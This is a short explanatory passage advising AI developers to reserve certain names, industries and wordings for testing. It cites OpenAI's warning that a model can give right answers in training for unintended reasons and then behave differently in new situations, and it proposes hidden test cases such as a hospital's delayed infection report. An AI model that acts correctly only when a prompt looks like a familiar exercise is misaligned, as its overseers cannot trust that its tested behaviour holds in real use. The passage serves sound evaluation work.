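A developer should reserve some names, industries and wordings for testing only. OpenAI warns that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. A model trained on kettle makers and their rivals may have learned only to repeat its verdict when a question looks like an exercise about kettles. The developer could test it with a case about a hospital's delay in reporting an infection, and reveal the hospital's name during an ordinary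 conversation about something else.
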